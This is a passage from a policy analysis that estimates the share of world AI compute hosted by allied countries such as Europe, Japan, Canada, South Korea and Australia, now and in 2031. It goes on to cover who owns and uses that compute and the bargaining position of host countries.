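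Japan's public AI supercomputer, ABCI, is smaller still. The national research institute AIST runs it, and its third version opened in 2025 with about 6,100 Nvidia H200 chips, which have the same peak speed as the H100. A newer public programme would be much larger. Brookings reports that Noetra, a company that Japan's industrial technology agency selected to build AI models for robots and factories, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips. Epoch AI's projection for Narvik implies about 8.8 H100e per Rubin chip, so the cluster would have about 240,000 H100e. Noetra's 44 investors include MUFG Bank. Brookings notes that the chips would be exposed to American jurisdiction even though Japanese organisations would run them.

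These sources allow only a rough estimate of Japan's operating capacity. KDDI's site, SoftBank's machines and ABCI add up to 60,000 to 80,000 H100e, or about 0.05 GW of IT power, if KDDI's site is full of B200-class chips. This total leaves out American cloud companies' data centers in Japan, which have no public chip counts. If the known machines were 10 to 20% of the country's total, the coverage that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimated for the world, Japan would have 300,000 to 800,000 H100e, or about 0.25 to 0.65 GW. That percentage is untested for Japan.

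American companies have promised to invest large sums in Japan. Introl's *Japan's $28 Billion AI Data Center Boom Collides with 10-Year Power Wait* puts hyperscalers' investment at $28 billion. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has presented his company's plans to Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, according to Shulman Advisory, a consultancy on Japanese energy. Dollar totals are a poor guide to capacity because they usually cover several years and include ordinary cloud services. Epoch AI's *Southgate Melbourne* (2026) estimates that a 41 MW site full of Nvidia chips cost $1.6 billion, or $39 million per megawatt. At that price, $28 billion would pay for about 720 MW if the companies spent all of it on AI data centers.

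Electricity is the main obstacle to expanding AI data centers in Japan. The ten-year wait for power in Introl's title is probably a worst case, since KDDI opened its site in under a year. Still, executives at a 2026 technology conference in Tokyo complained about limited supply, competition with households and regulation. According to Blockport's *Japan Scrambles to Grow AI Data Centers Amid Power Crunch*, companies want sites close to Tokyo and Osaka to give users quick answers, which adds demand to the most strained grids.

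Data center developers in Japan are slowly moving beyond the Tokyo and Osaka areas. Washinmura (2026) reports a survey by the trade publication Nikkei xTECH in which 24 companies planned 38 new or expanded data centers between 2026 and 2030. Of the 35 with a firm location, 13 were outside those two areas. Only five of the planned facilities would receive more than 100 MW. The survey covers all data centers, not only those for AI, and companies that did not respond may have larger plans, but the results do not suggest that Japan will host many gigawatt sites by 2030.

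One of the largest regional projects is in Akita, in northern Japan, where Japanese and American companies plan to build up to 500 MW of capacity with the prefecture and the city. Shulman Advisory's *Japan Data Center Update 30* (2026) reports that Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund of the United Arab Emirates, may invest several hundred billion yen or more. The Fouju campus in France also has Emirati funding, so if Mubadala invests in Akita, a Gulf state would part-own two of the largest planned sites in allied countries.

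### Australia

Australia now has a documented AI data center of moderate size, although Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major one in June 2026. Firmus, an Australian company, has installed chips in Melbourne as the first stage of Project Southgate. Epoch AI puts the site at 41 MW of IT power and 46,000 H100 equivalents, based on the 18,400 Nvidia GB300 chips that Firmus announced. A satellite image from May showed enough cooling equipment for all the chips, but construction did not look quite complete, so Epoch AI allowed another three months and estimated an opening date of August 2026.

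Firmus is behind its original schedule, which was to open sites in Melbourne and Tasmania with a combined 150 MW by April 2026 for A$4.5 billion, according to Energy Connects' *Nvidia Partners in $2.9 Billion Australia Data Center Drive*. By August, Melbourne had 41 MW, about a quarter of that total, or somewhat more if the 150 MW includes cooling. The company says it could expand Southgate to 1.6 GW by 2028 for A$73.3 billion, which would mean adding more than 1.4 GW in two years. The expansion would also support 5.1 GW of new wind, solar and hydropower, equal to about 5% of Australia's installed capacity, so the schedule depends on building power plants as well as data centers.

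Separately, OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with the Australian data center company NEXTDC, under which it would be the first major customer of a 550 MW campus in Sydney called S7. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, understands that OpenAI's demand would be enough to make the project economically feasible. But such memoranda are usually not binding, and OpenAI has stepped back from similar projects in Norway and Britain. NEXTDC expects to deliver the first phase in the second half of 2027, according to iTnews' *NEXTDC to build AI campus and GPU "supercluster" in Sydney*. If OpenAI left, NEXTDC would still own the land, which it bought for around A$353 million in 2024, and could look for another tenant.

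Forecasts for all Australian data centers suggest that developers will build only a small part of their announced capacity by 2030. The law firm Allens counts about 14.8 GW of planned capacity across more than 300 projects in 2026, up around 65% in less than a year. It says investors are willing and the problem is certainty of delivery. Introl's *OpenAI's $7 Billion Australia Push* forecasts that total capacity will grow from 1.5 GW to just over 3.1 GW by 2030. That increase would be about a ninth of the planned capacity, and some of it would be used for computing other than AI.

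## The combined allied share today and in 2031

The allied group probably hosts about 6% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2026. Documented sites alone account for about 3%, and trade data are consistent with as much as 11%. Projects announced so far suggest a share of about 5% in 2031, with a range of 3 to 8%. Europe accounts for most of the total at both dates, so the estimates depend most on its share.

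### Europe's share at the end of 2026

Europe 2031 assumes that Europe now has roughly 5% of the world's AI compute, down from the 6 to 7% that analysts reported for early 2025. Its other figures point to a lower share. It puts world capacity at about 30 GW at the start of 2026 and current growth at about 2.2-fold a year:

- 30 GW × 2.2 = 66 GW worldwide at the end of 2026.
- Europe's 2 GW ÷ 66 GW = 3%.

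A 5% share at the end of the year would require 3.3 GW. The 5% might instead describe the start of 2026, when it would have meant 1.5 GW. In that case, Europe would have gained 0.5 GW during the year, or 1.4% of the 36 GW added worldwide.

Trade data make such a small gain hard to believe. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* counts imports under three customs codes covering servers, graphics processors and their parts. Between 2022 and the first seven months of 2025, average monthly imports rose by 55% in the EU and by 170% in the United States. The codes also cover ordinary equipment, so the increase since 2022 is a better guide to AI chips than the total. In absolute terms, the EU's increase was 11% of the American one. If the United States received 72% of new AI compute in 2025, as Banyan Hill reports from Epoch AI's data, the same ratio would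 put the EU's share at about 8%.

That calculation assumes that trade in ordinary servers stayed flat. If it grew by 20% in both places, the EU's share falls to 6%. Some of the equipment may also have left the EU later. Even so, the trade figures suggest that Europe received several times 1.4% of new chips, and Britain, Norway and Switzerland would add to the EU figure.

The world total of 30 GW may also be too high. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a whole data center draws roughly twice as much as its chips alone, according to Epoch AI. If every H100e used as much power as an H100, the total would be 28 GW. But a B200 uses about 30% less power for the same compute, and about 13 million of the 20 million H100e were less than a year old. If all of those were as efficient as the B200, the total was about 22 GW. Growth of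 2.2-fold would then bring it to 49 GW at the end of 2026, and Europe's 2 GW would be 4% of that. Epoch AI says only that AI compute drew "tens of gigawatts" worldwide in July 2026, which fits either figure.

Europe's share also depends on the type of power measured. If its 2 GW is IT power and the 30 GW is total facility power, Europe's total facility power would be about 2.8 GW, or 4.2% of 66 GW.

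The growth rate of 2.2 is less of a problem. Epoch AI finds that the world's compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, but it measures compute in H100e, and each new generation of chips does more work per watt. Both rates can be right if the average chip in use became about 18% more efficient over the year.

A site count therefore puts Europe at 3 to 4%, while the trade data put the EU alone at 6 to 8% of new compute in 2025. Europe 2031's estimate of 5% lies between the two, so it is a reasonable central value even though its own site database does not support it.

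Europe's share has fallen because US capacity grew faster. According to Federal Reserve data on the clusters that Epoch AI lists, EU capacity grew fivefold between January 2023 and July 2025, while US capacity grew almost 18-fold. The EU's share of the listed capacity fell from 10% to 4%. The list's incomplete coverage can't easily explain so large a gap in growth.

### Adding Canada, Japan and South Korea

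Estimates for the other members are rougher. BCG's 0.3 GW for Canada is the only published national total among them. Known machines in Japan total about 0.05 GW, and the rough estimate for the whole country is 0.25 to 0.65 GW. South Korea probably has tens of megawatts, or at most a few hundred.

The table shows these figures as shares of a world total of 66 GW at the end of 2026. The low case uses only documented capacity and lowers Europe's 2 GW to 1.8 GW, because the forecast may have included the British and Norwegian projects that are running late. The central case uses 5% for Europe, the middle of the range for Japan, and 0.1 GW for South Korea.

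| Member | Low | Central |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 1.8 GW (2.8%) | 3.3 GW (5.0%) |
| Canada | 0.3 GW (0.5%) | 0.3 GW (0.5%) |
| Japan | 0.05 GW (0.1%) | 0.45 GW (0.7%) |
| South Korea | 0.05 GW (0.1%) | 0.1 GW (0.2%) |
| Allied group | 2.2 GW (3.3%) | 4.2 GW (6.3%) |

Errors in the last three rows have little effect on the group's share. Doubling the central estimates for both Japan and South Korea would raise it by less than one percentage point, while reducing Europe's share from 5% to 3% would lower it by two points.

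### How much higher the share could be

A high estimate has to start with the 18% of AI compute that Epoch AI's customs data leave for all countries except the United States and China, counting chips delivered up to June 2026. In the first half of 2026, the United States received 78% of new compute. If it kept that share and China kept its 10%, everyone else received 12% of the roughly 20 million H100e sold in the second half, and their share of all AI compute fell to about 16% by December.

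Countries outside the allied group hold part of this 16%. India has 1.6% of the world's compute, according to a Hindi-language explainer by the Indian news site ABP Live, but the explainer gives no source. DayOne's campus in Johor, Malaysia, has 473 MW of IT power. If it has as much compute per megawatt as the CoreWeave site in Norway, it holds about 570,000 H100e, or 1% of the world total. Subtracting both leaves 13.4%.

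Singapore, the Gulf states, Taiwan, Brazil, Australia, the rest of Malaysia and many smaller countries also host AI chips, but there is no reliable total for any of them. If together they hold another 2.6%, as much as India and the Johor campus combined, the allied group's share would be 10.8%.

That assumption is generous to the allies, because the countries in question include several of the world's busiest locations for new data centers. But the central estimate of 6% seems too low. It leaves about 10% of the world's compute, more than 5 million H100e, in countries outside the group, and India and the Johor campus account for only a quarter of that.

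Site counts mostly leave out the ordinary cloud data centers of American companies in cities such as Frankfurt, Dublin, London and Tokyo, and these are the most likely places for some of the missing chips. The central estimate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

The ceiling is somewhat uncertain because China's total is, according to ChinaTalk, "unknowable for any tight ranges". For every million H100e that an estimate of the chips inside China misses, the other countries' share at the end of 2026 would be almost two percentage points lower than 16%.

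### Gigawatts or H100e, and with or without Australia

The choice of unit changes China's share far more than the allies'. Europe 2031 puts China at 11.5% of world AI compute in gigawatts and about 5% in H100e, which implies that Chinese chips need about 2.5 times as much power for the same compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* also gives 5% for the end of 2025, but it counts only chips owned by Chinese companies and excludes smuggled ones. This is one reason its figure is lower than the 10% in the customs data, which count chips by location.

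When China's share falls from 11.5% to 5%, the other shares grow by about 7% of their size, since they then add up to 95% instead of 88.5%. Europe's 5% becomes 5.4%, and the allied group's 6.3% becomes 6.8%. European sites mostly use the same Nvidia chips as American ones, so the ratio between the European and American shares barely changes.

Comparing a forecast for Europe with last year's world total causes a larger error and can triple Europe's apparent share. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a world total of 17.1 million H100e. Europe's 2 GW would provide 1.1 to 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2026, which is 6 to 10% of Stanford's total. But designers will have sold about 53 million H100e by then, so Europe's share would be 2 to 3%.

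Including Australia adds almost nothing to the allied share today. The one documented large site, in Melbourne, has 46,000 H100e, less than 0.1% of the world total, and even ten times as much would add less than one percentage point. In 2031, Australia would add 0.6 points if developers finished both Firmus's planned 1.6 GW and the 550 MW campus in Sydney.

Other changes in membership matter more in 2031. France accounts for 37% of the European total in Europe 2031, or 2.1% of the world's capacity, so leaving it out would cut the group's announced share by about a quarter. Including or excluding Norway changes the share by 0.5 percentage points. Adding the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which have announced 8.5 GW of gigawatt-scale projects, would raise it by 2.3 points.

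### World capacity in 2031

Europe 2031 forecasts 373 GW of AI capacity worldwide in 2031, more than twelve times the total at the start of 2026. It adapts an April 2025 forecast of 435 GW by 2030 from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Its figure is lower because it projects that annual growth, which was 3.4-fold in earlier years, will slow from 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031.

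The main reason for the slowdown is the limited supply of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips and are complex and slow to make. Building on an estimate by the chip researcher Dylan Patel, Europe 2031 assumes the world will have about 700 of these machines by 2031, which could in theory produce 780 to 870 GW of AI chips from 2026 onwards. Phones and ordinary computers need some of the same machines, and shortages of memory or packaging could also limit production. If AI chips took half of the EUV capacity, the total would be 390 to 430 GW.

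The forecast requires 343 GW of new capacity, which is 40 to 44% of what the machines could produce. If AI chips took only 30% of that output, the world would end up with about 265 to 290 GW. The same number of allied megawatts would then be a larger share of the total, but a chip shortage would probably also delay allied projects.

The regional split in the forecast, with gigawatts by simple multiplication, is as follows.

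| Region | Share in 2031 | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A little under 70% | About 255 GW |
| China | About 15% | 56 GW |
| Europe | Just above 5% | Almost 21 GW |
| All other countries | About 11% | 41 GW |

Europe 2031 bases China's share on forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project, derives Europe's from a list of sites, and assigns the remainder to the United States.

Combining a list of sites with a worldwide growth trend biases later shares downward, because the trend includes capacity that nobody has announced yet, while the list contains mostly announced projects. Many of the sites that will open in 2031 have no developer today, so a list made in 2026 has to leave them out. This may explain part of why Europe's share rises from 5% to 8% in 2028 and then drops back to just above 5%.

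The 8% figure for 2028 looks too optimistic. World capacity would be about 130 to 175 GW at the end of that year if growth slowed gradually, so Europe would need 10 to 14 GW to reach that share. It would have to build five to seven times its present total in two years. Fouju, the largest approved French project, will probably not run its first chips before the middle of 2028.

The forecast also gives the United States a smaller share than the recent trend suggests. The United States received 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026. About 92% of the capacity in the 2031 forecast will be newer than January 2026, so the American share in 2031 should be close to the country's share of new chips over the next five years. Part of the difference arises because the forecast measures capacity in power rather than H100e. If Chinese chips still need 2.5 times as much power per H100e in 2031, the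 American share in H100e would be about 75%, China's 7% and Europe's 6%. The rest of the difference requires developers to send a larger part of their chips abroad than they do now, and Europe 2031 supports that mainly with announcements.

### The allied total from announcements

Europe 2031's 21 GW for Europe already includes Britain and Norway. Its list of gigawatt-scale projects elsewhere has 4 GW in South Korea and 3.6 GW in Canada:

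- 21 + 4 + 3.6 = 28.6 GW.
- 28.6 ÷ 373 = 7.7% of world capacity.

Japan has no gigawatt-scale project on the list, but SoftBank's announced sites, the Akita project and the Noetra cluster add up to about 1 GW, which raises the allied share to 7.9%. South Korea's 2.4 GW Donghae campus, which is newer than the list, brings the allied total to 32 GW, or 8.6%. Canada's Wonder Valley proposal would add another two percentage points, but it is too speculative to count.

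Europe 2031 provides a check on the non-European part of the allied share. It forecasts 41 GW in all countries other than the United States, China and the European ones, but the gigawatt-scale projects it lists in those countries total only about 24 GW. Smaller sites and unannounced projects would have to supply the other 17 GW. South Korea and Canada account for about a third of the 24 GW. If non-European allies also had a third of the full 41 GW, they would have about 13 GW, which is 2 GW more than the 11 GW counted here for South Korea, Canada and Japan. That would raise the allied share by half a percentage point.

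Lists of planned projects go out of date quickly. The Federal Reserve used Epoch AI's July 2025 cluster list to add up the capacity planned outside China to 2030. The EU accounted for about 2.6 million H100 equivalents (H100e), or 3.4% of the total. Additions dated 2028 made up almost nine-tenths of the EU figure, which suggests that it depended on one or two projects. Less than a year later, Europe 2031's list implied several times as much, well over 10 million H100e, though for a much wider area than the EU.

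In the same data, the EU has less than a tenth of the planned capacity in the "rest of world" category. That category more than triples in the final year, and the 5 GW campus planned in Abu Dhabi would account for most of the increase. One announcement in the Gulf can therefore lower the allies' share of planned capacity by more than most of their own projects raise it.

### Discounting projects that slip or fail

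Europe 2031 suggests no discount for announced projects that fail, so any percentage has to come from other evidence. That evidence varies widely.

Richardson and colleagues found reported setbacks in 12% of data center projects outside the United States. If all of those failed and the rest opened on time, developers would deliver 88% of the capacity. That figure is a best case because the data end in 2024, before most of the gigawatt announcements, and news reports miss some delays.

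S&P Global expects European data centers of all kinds to add roughly 15 GW by 2030. If AI took two-thirds of that growth, it would get 10 GW, about half the 19 GW that *Europe 2031* projects AI sites will add by 2031.

Two late projects, Nscale's at Glomfjord in Norway and Firmus's in Australia, show a lower rate, each with only about a quarter of its planned capacity running several months after its target date. Both companies are still building and may well finish long before 2031. A quarter is a reasonable low case for the whole group only because many of the larger projects have no grid connection, tenant or funding.

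The discount should apply only to new capacity. The allied group already has about 2.9 GW in this calculation, counting Europe's 2 GW and the central estimates for the others. The remaining 30 GW are not yet running. The calculation keeps world capacity at 373 GW because Europe 2031 expects chip production to set the total and developers to install the chips elsewhere if an allied project fails.

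| New allied capacity running by 2031 | Allied total | Share of 373 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.4 GW | 2.8% |
| 50% | 17.9 GW | 4.8% |
| 88% | 29.3 GW | 7.8% |
| 100% | 32.9 GW | 8.8% |

Half is the best central value, which gives an allied share of about 5%. Developers will probably deliver less than half of the present list on schedule, but projects announced between now and 2028 could still open by 2031 and make up some of the shortfall. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW site takes two to three and a half years to get power in the countries they modelled, so a project approved in early 2028 could just open in time.

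Extrapolating from recent deliveries gives a similar share. If the United States and China keep receiving 78% and 10% of new compute, 12% is left for everyone else. The allied group would need nearly half of that to reach 5% of the world total, and two-thirds of it to reach 8%. Reaching 8% would be easier if American companies put more of their new chips abroad, for instance because they ran out of power at home.

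The share in 2031 would then be about the same as today's central estimate, or slightly lower, while allied capacity would grow from 2.9 or 4.2 GW to about 18 GW. Even in the central case, the allies would therefore need four to six times their present capacity just to keep their share from falling much.

### If Europe reached 15%

Europe 2031's epilogue describes a different future, in which European governments adopt a much more ambitious policy in 2026 and aim for 15% of world AI compute by 2031. One reason for the 15% target is that it would put Europe on track towards a share of compute close to its roughly 25% share of the world economy. Most of the additional capacity would open in 2030 and 2031, since large sites take years to build. The sites would go wherever grid connections were available, especially in the Nordic countries, France and Iberia.

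Fifteen percent of 373 GW is 56 GW, or 35 GW more than in the default forecast. Europe 2031 projects that most of the gain would come from the United States' share, which would fall by about nine percentage points, or 34 GW. China's share would fall by about 1.5 points, because American companies would send Europe some chips that would otherwise go to China, and other countries' shares would fall slightly. These losses add up to a little more than Europe's gain, so the figures are only approximate.

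If South Korea, Canada and Japan reached their announced capacity, the allied group would then have about 68 GW, or 18% of the world total. If developers built only half of the new capacity in every member country, the group would have about 35 GW, or 9.5%. That share is roughly double the central estimate for 2031 but less than the high estimate for today.

Building the extra 35 GW would go far beyond current policy. At $39 million per megawatt of IT power, Epoch AI's estimate for Firmus's Melbourne site, it would cost about $1.4 trillion if the 35 GW were all IT power, or about $1 trillion if the figure included cooling and other overhead. The EU's planned gigafactories would cost about €30 billion, roughly 3% as much. Europe's total of 56 GW would also be more than one and a half times the 36 GW that S&P Global expects all European data centers, including those not used for AI, to use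 in 2030.

Governments would not have to pay the whole bill. Europe 2031 expects them to attract American AI companies and to use Europe's position in the chip supply chain to obtain more American chips for their own projects. The Dutch company ASML makes all the world's EUV machines, which chip producers need. In the 15% scenario, Europe would therefore use bargaining power it already has to gain a larger host share, whereas in most arguments for hosting, the bargaining power comes from the host share itself.

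## Who owns and uses the compute that allies host

American companies probably own about half of the AI compute outside the United States and China, and they rent some of the rest. Nobody has published a measurement for the allied group alone. The large American cloud companies build data centers worldwide, but *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes that the exact distribution across countries is not public. An estimate therefore has to combine data on who owns the world's chips with data on where the chips are.

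### How Epoch AI assigns chips to owners

Epoch AI's AI Chip Owners database divides each designer's chip sales among buyers. It assigns Google's TPUs to Google, Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon and Huawei's chips to Chinese customers. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because Nvidia has many customers and rarely names them.

About half of Nvidia's data center revenue came from its largest customers in most quarters of 2025, according to its earnings reports. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among companies. The research firm Omdia, for example, estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and Meta bought 224,000.

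Epoch AI then compares the results with the companies' capital spending. If Meta had kept its 2024 share of Nvidia's data center revenue, about 11%, the share of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen in 2025. That seemed implausible during an AI building boom, so Epoch AI raised Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue to about 13%. It also adds 3 to 6% to the hyperscalers' chip counts because they pay less per server than other buyers.

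Ownership here means control, not legal title. Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company rather than the laboratory renting them, and jointly owned sites to the technology company involved. On this basis, it estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The table divides the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, and its last row is the remainder.

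| Owner | Million H100e | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Five American hyperscalers | 14.2 | 71% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.55 | 3% |
| Chinese customers, official purchases | 1.0 | 5% |
| Chinese customers, smuggled chips | 0.7 | 3% |
| Everyone else | 2.7 | 14% |

The hyperscalers' 71% share may be slightly too low. Epoch AI published the figure on 14 April 2026 and a day later corrected an error that had added about 1 million H100e to the "other" owners and to the world total (Epoch AI, 2026). If the 71% includes that error, the true share is about 75%.

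### The American share of compute abroad

The hyperscalers' 71% is almost the same as the 72% of compute located in the United States, but the two figures describe different sets of chips. Some American-owned chips are abroad, and other owners have chips in the United States. Epoch AI considers the location of chips outside the scope of its ownership data. Comparing the two datasets still gives a minimum for American-owned compute abroad at the end of 2025:

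- The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI owned about 15.6 million H100e.
- About 13.6 million H100e were in the United States, according to the yearly shares that Banyan Hill reports.
- Even if these seven companies owned every AI chip in the United States, they had at least 2.0 million H100e abroad.
- With about 2 million H100e in China, the rest of the world had about 4.4 million, so these companies owned at least 45% of it.

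The result is sensitive to small errors because it is the difference between two large estimates. If the United States hosted 72% of the stock at that date instead of 68%, the minimum would fall to a third. If the hyperscalers owned 75% of the world's compute, the minimum would rise to almost two-thirds.

Richardson and colleagues reached a similar figure with a different method. They recorded who operates each of the 775 data center projects in their dataset, all outside the United States, counting a company as an operator if it runs the site or provides its cloud services. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but those projects made up 48% of the total value, so the average American project was worth about four times as much as the average of the rest. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of value was 56%.

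The researchers could not identify an operator for a quarter of the AI projects by value. Leaving those out raises the American share to 75%. Their search for "sovereign compute projects" in each country probably found more government-backed sites and fewer ordinary cloud data centers than a random sample would have. The dataset also mixes existing and planned projects and ends in the third quarter of 2024.

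The American share also varies between allies. In South Korea, Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. Europe is more dependent on American companies. The European Data Centre Association, an industry group, expects investment of €176 billion in European data centers of all kinds between 2026 and 2031. Its secretary general, Michael Winterson, says "by far the largest share" comes from American companies, according to Techzine's *Europe's data center market booms*.

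Some of the American money goes into buildings instead of chips. SOMO's *EU's data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power* finds that American technology companies and co-location companies have the most upcoming data centers in Europe. Co-location companies provide the building, power and cooling for customers' own servers. SOMO, a Dutch nonprofit that investigates multinational companies, warns that this could create an "illusion of sovereignty", because the data centers would be in Europe but still depend on foreign capital and customers.

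### Neoclouds and sovereign AI projects

Much of the compute in the table's last row belongs to *neoclouds*, newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips. There are at least dozens, including the American companies Lambda and Crusoe, Nebius in the Netherlands and Nscale in Britain. CoreWeave is by far the largest. It has cited an outside estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined.

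CoreWeave's size is also the best documented, because it is a listed company that does little besides rent out AI computing capacity. It disclosed 250,000 chips and 360 MW at the end of 2024, then reported its megawatts each quarter, which reached 850 MW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted the added megawatts into chips using Nvidia's sales mix. As a check, it calculated that this many chips should have earned $4.9 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion that CoreWeave reported.

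Neoclouds headquartered in allied countries do not necessarily serve allied users. Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds and rents them to its own customers. Nscale's site at Narvik, for example, would count as British by ownership even though its main customers are American.

Many neoclouds also take part in *sovereign AI* projects. Nvidia uses this term for computing projects that governments outside the United States support to strengthen their own AI capabilities. Such projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025. Nvidia said the main customers were in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain, and all of these except Singapore belong to the allied group.

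Epoch AI finds that companies own most of this hardware. Governments tend to help with permits, subsidies or promises to buy computing time, while companies raise most of the money and buy the chips. The EU's gigafactories follow this pattern. Public supercomputers such as JUPITER in Germany are the exception.

Sovereign AI is large enough to affect the estimate of the allied host share. Nvidia shipped roughly 8 to 9 million H100e in 2025, so 15% would be about 1.3 million, or 6% of the world stock. That alone would equal the central estimate for everything the allied group hosts, leaving nothing for American cloud companies' data centers in Frankfurt, Dublin or Tokyo. Some of the sovereign AI revenue came from Singapore and other countries outside the group, and some of the chips were probably not yet running. Still, the figure suggests that the allied share is above the central estimate,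 toward the high estimate of 11%.

The figures for sovereign projects are also consistent with the ownership calculation. Their 1.3 million H100e and the 2.0 million or more that American companies own abroad add up to three-quarters of the 4.4 million outside the United States and China. Epoch AI thinks the two groups overlap little, if at all.

### What the frontier labs use

Frontier labs, the companies that build the strongest models, use much less compute than the hyperscalers own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute that five American labs had for research, training and inference in December 2025. The last column lists large US sites linked to each lab in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) and ownership data.

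| Lab | Million H100e used | 90% interval | Large American sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Abilene, Texas: 0.25 million (September 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Not found |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | New Carlisle, Indiana: 0.47 million; probably a Mississippi site with 0.2 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Not found |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Colossus 1 and 2, Memphis: 0.55 million |

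The five labs together used about 6.1 million H100e. That was 38% of the chips running at the end of 2025 if installation took three months, or about half if it took six months. Cloud customers, advertising and recommendation systems, and smaller AI companies used the rest.

OpenAI's figure is the most reliable of the large ones because the company disclosed its capacity, 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this into a chip count, and its second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending, was almost the same at 1.64 million H100e. Anthropic's figure depends mainly on a leaked memo from its competitor OpenAI, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders cannot see how those companies divide their chips between their labs and their other businesses.

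None of these estimates includes a breakdown by country. The American sites in the table account for about 40% of the compute that OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI used. The location of the other 60% is unknown, though much of it is probably in other American data centers. The clearest candidate in an allied country is CoreWeave's site at Øvrebø in Norway, which OpenAI may use. If it does, the site's 51,000 H100e would be 3% of OpenAI's total at the end of 2025.

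### Training or everyday use

In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and half for inference, while Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training. Known allied sites are too small for the largest final training runs, but Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Many experiments need far fewer chips, so a lab could run them at a site the size of Øvrebø.

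American labs probably use allied data centers mainly for inference. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic through their own clouds, which have regions in many allied countries. This business used roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Microsoft's servers may have added up to 25% to the compute that OpenAI itself controlled. Epoch AI does not know how much of either ran outside the United States.

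European models often run on American-owned chips too. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, describes developers training large models on European public supercomputers, such as LUMI in Finland or Leonardo in Italy, and then running them on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's servers. It argues that public spending on training machines may partly miss its purpose as inference grows. The criticism applies less to countries that are gaining domestic inference providers, and the foundation sees a new group of such providers emerging in Europe.

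Losing inference capacity in Europe could be costly for American companies, especially where customers must keep their data in the country. But the companies can often serve other customers from abroad.

### Remote users

A developer in San Francisco can rent chips in Norway, start a job over the internet and receive the results without anyone in Norway handling the model. Several companies may stand between the host government and that user. At Sherwood in Canada, for example, Bell's tenants, Cerebras and CoreWeave, will have their own customers, who will decide what the hardware runs and may sell a service to millions of other people.

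The host country cannot tell from a site's permits and electricity use alone which model is running or who is using it. The user may not be American. According to Epoch AI, Oracle's AI cloud customers include ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

The operator has to know which customer is renting the chips, how many and for how long, though not necessarily what the customer is computing. Richardson and colleagues cite earlier proposals to make operators keep such records, check AI companies' commitments about their use of compute, and enforce rules. A host country could require this by law of any operator on its territory, including an American one. Without such a law, the host depends on what the operator chooses to disclose.

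The chips' owner and the model's developer can also be different companies. If Amazon runs an Anthropic model in Frankfurt, Anthropic may not be able to reassign those chips to its own research, because Amazon controls them. A German rule about the data center would bind Amazon, while complying with a rule about the model's behaviour would also require Anthropic's cooperation.

### What foreign ownership changes for the host

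*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) defines sovereignty over AI infrastructure as operational control, meaning the ability to observe a system, make and check decisions about it, and carry them out. A country that hosts foreign-owned chips has only part of this control, since it can shut the chips down but cannot direct their use.

Above all, a host gives up the power to decide who gets the compute. When Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the chips stayed where they were but began to serve a different company. A foreign owner of an allied site could likewise shift capacity from local customers to an American lab. This matters more in a shortage, and Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% that year.

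Foreign ownership also gives the owner's government some influence over the compute. Richardson and colleagues suggest that the United States could, in addition to controlling chip exports, use American operators to regulate compute already installed abroad.

The host country keeps its legal powers over a data center, and foreign ownership can make those powers more useful in negotiations. If France restricted Mistral's data center, the losses would fall on a French company and its lenders, whereas restrictions on an American-owned site would hurt an American company. Restrictions at Narvik would first hurt Nscale, which is British. A joint Norwegian and British measure against Microsoft there could therefore do more immediate damage to Nscale than to Microsoft.

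The amount at stake for American companies is modest. If the allied group hosted 6% of the world's compute at the end of 2025 and American companies owned half of that, they had about 0.6 million H100e there, or 4% of their total. If the group hosted 11% and American companies owned three-quarters, the share of their total would be about 11%. They could also lose capacity they rent at sites like Narvik, which these ownership figures exclude.

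## When a share of capacity gives hosts bargaining weight

Probably 4 to 11% of American companies' AI compute is in allied countries. Losing it would hurt the companies, but they would make concessions to keep it only if their *outside option*, the best they can do without an agreement, were worse than conceding. A *host coalition* is a set of countries that sets common conditions for AI data centers on its territory. Its *bargaining weight* is the losses it can impose by refusing, relative to its own losses from refusing. Both change over the life of a project, because a company that has not yet chosen a site can go elsewhere more cheaply than one whose chips are already running.

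### How fast the rest of the world replaces a share

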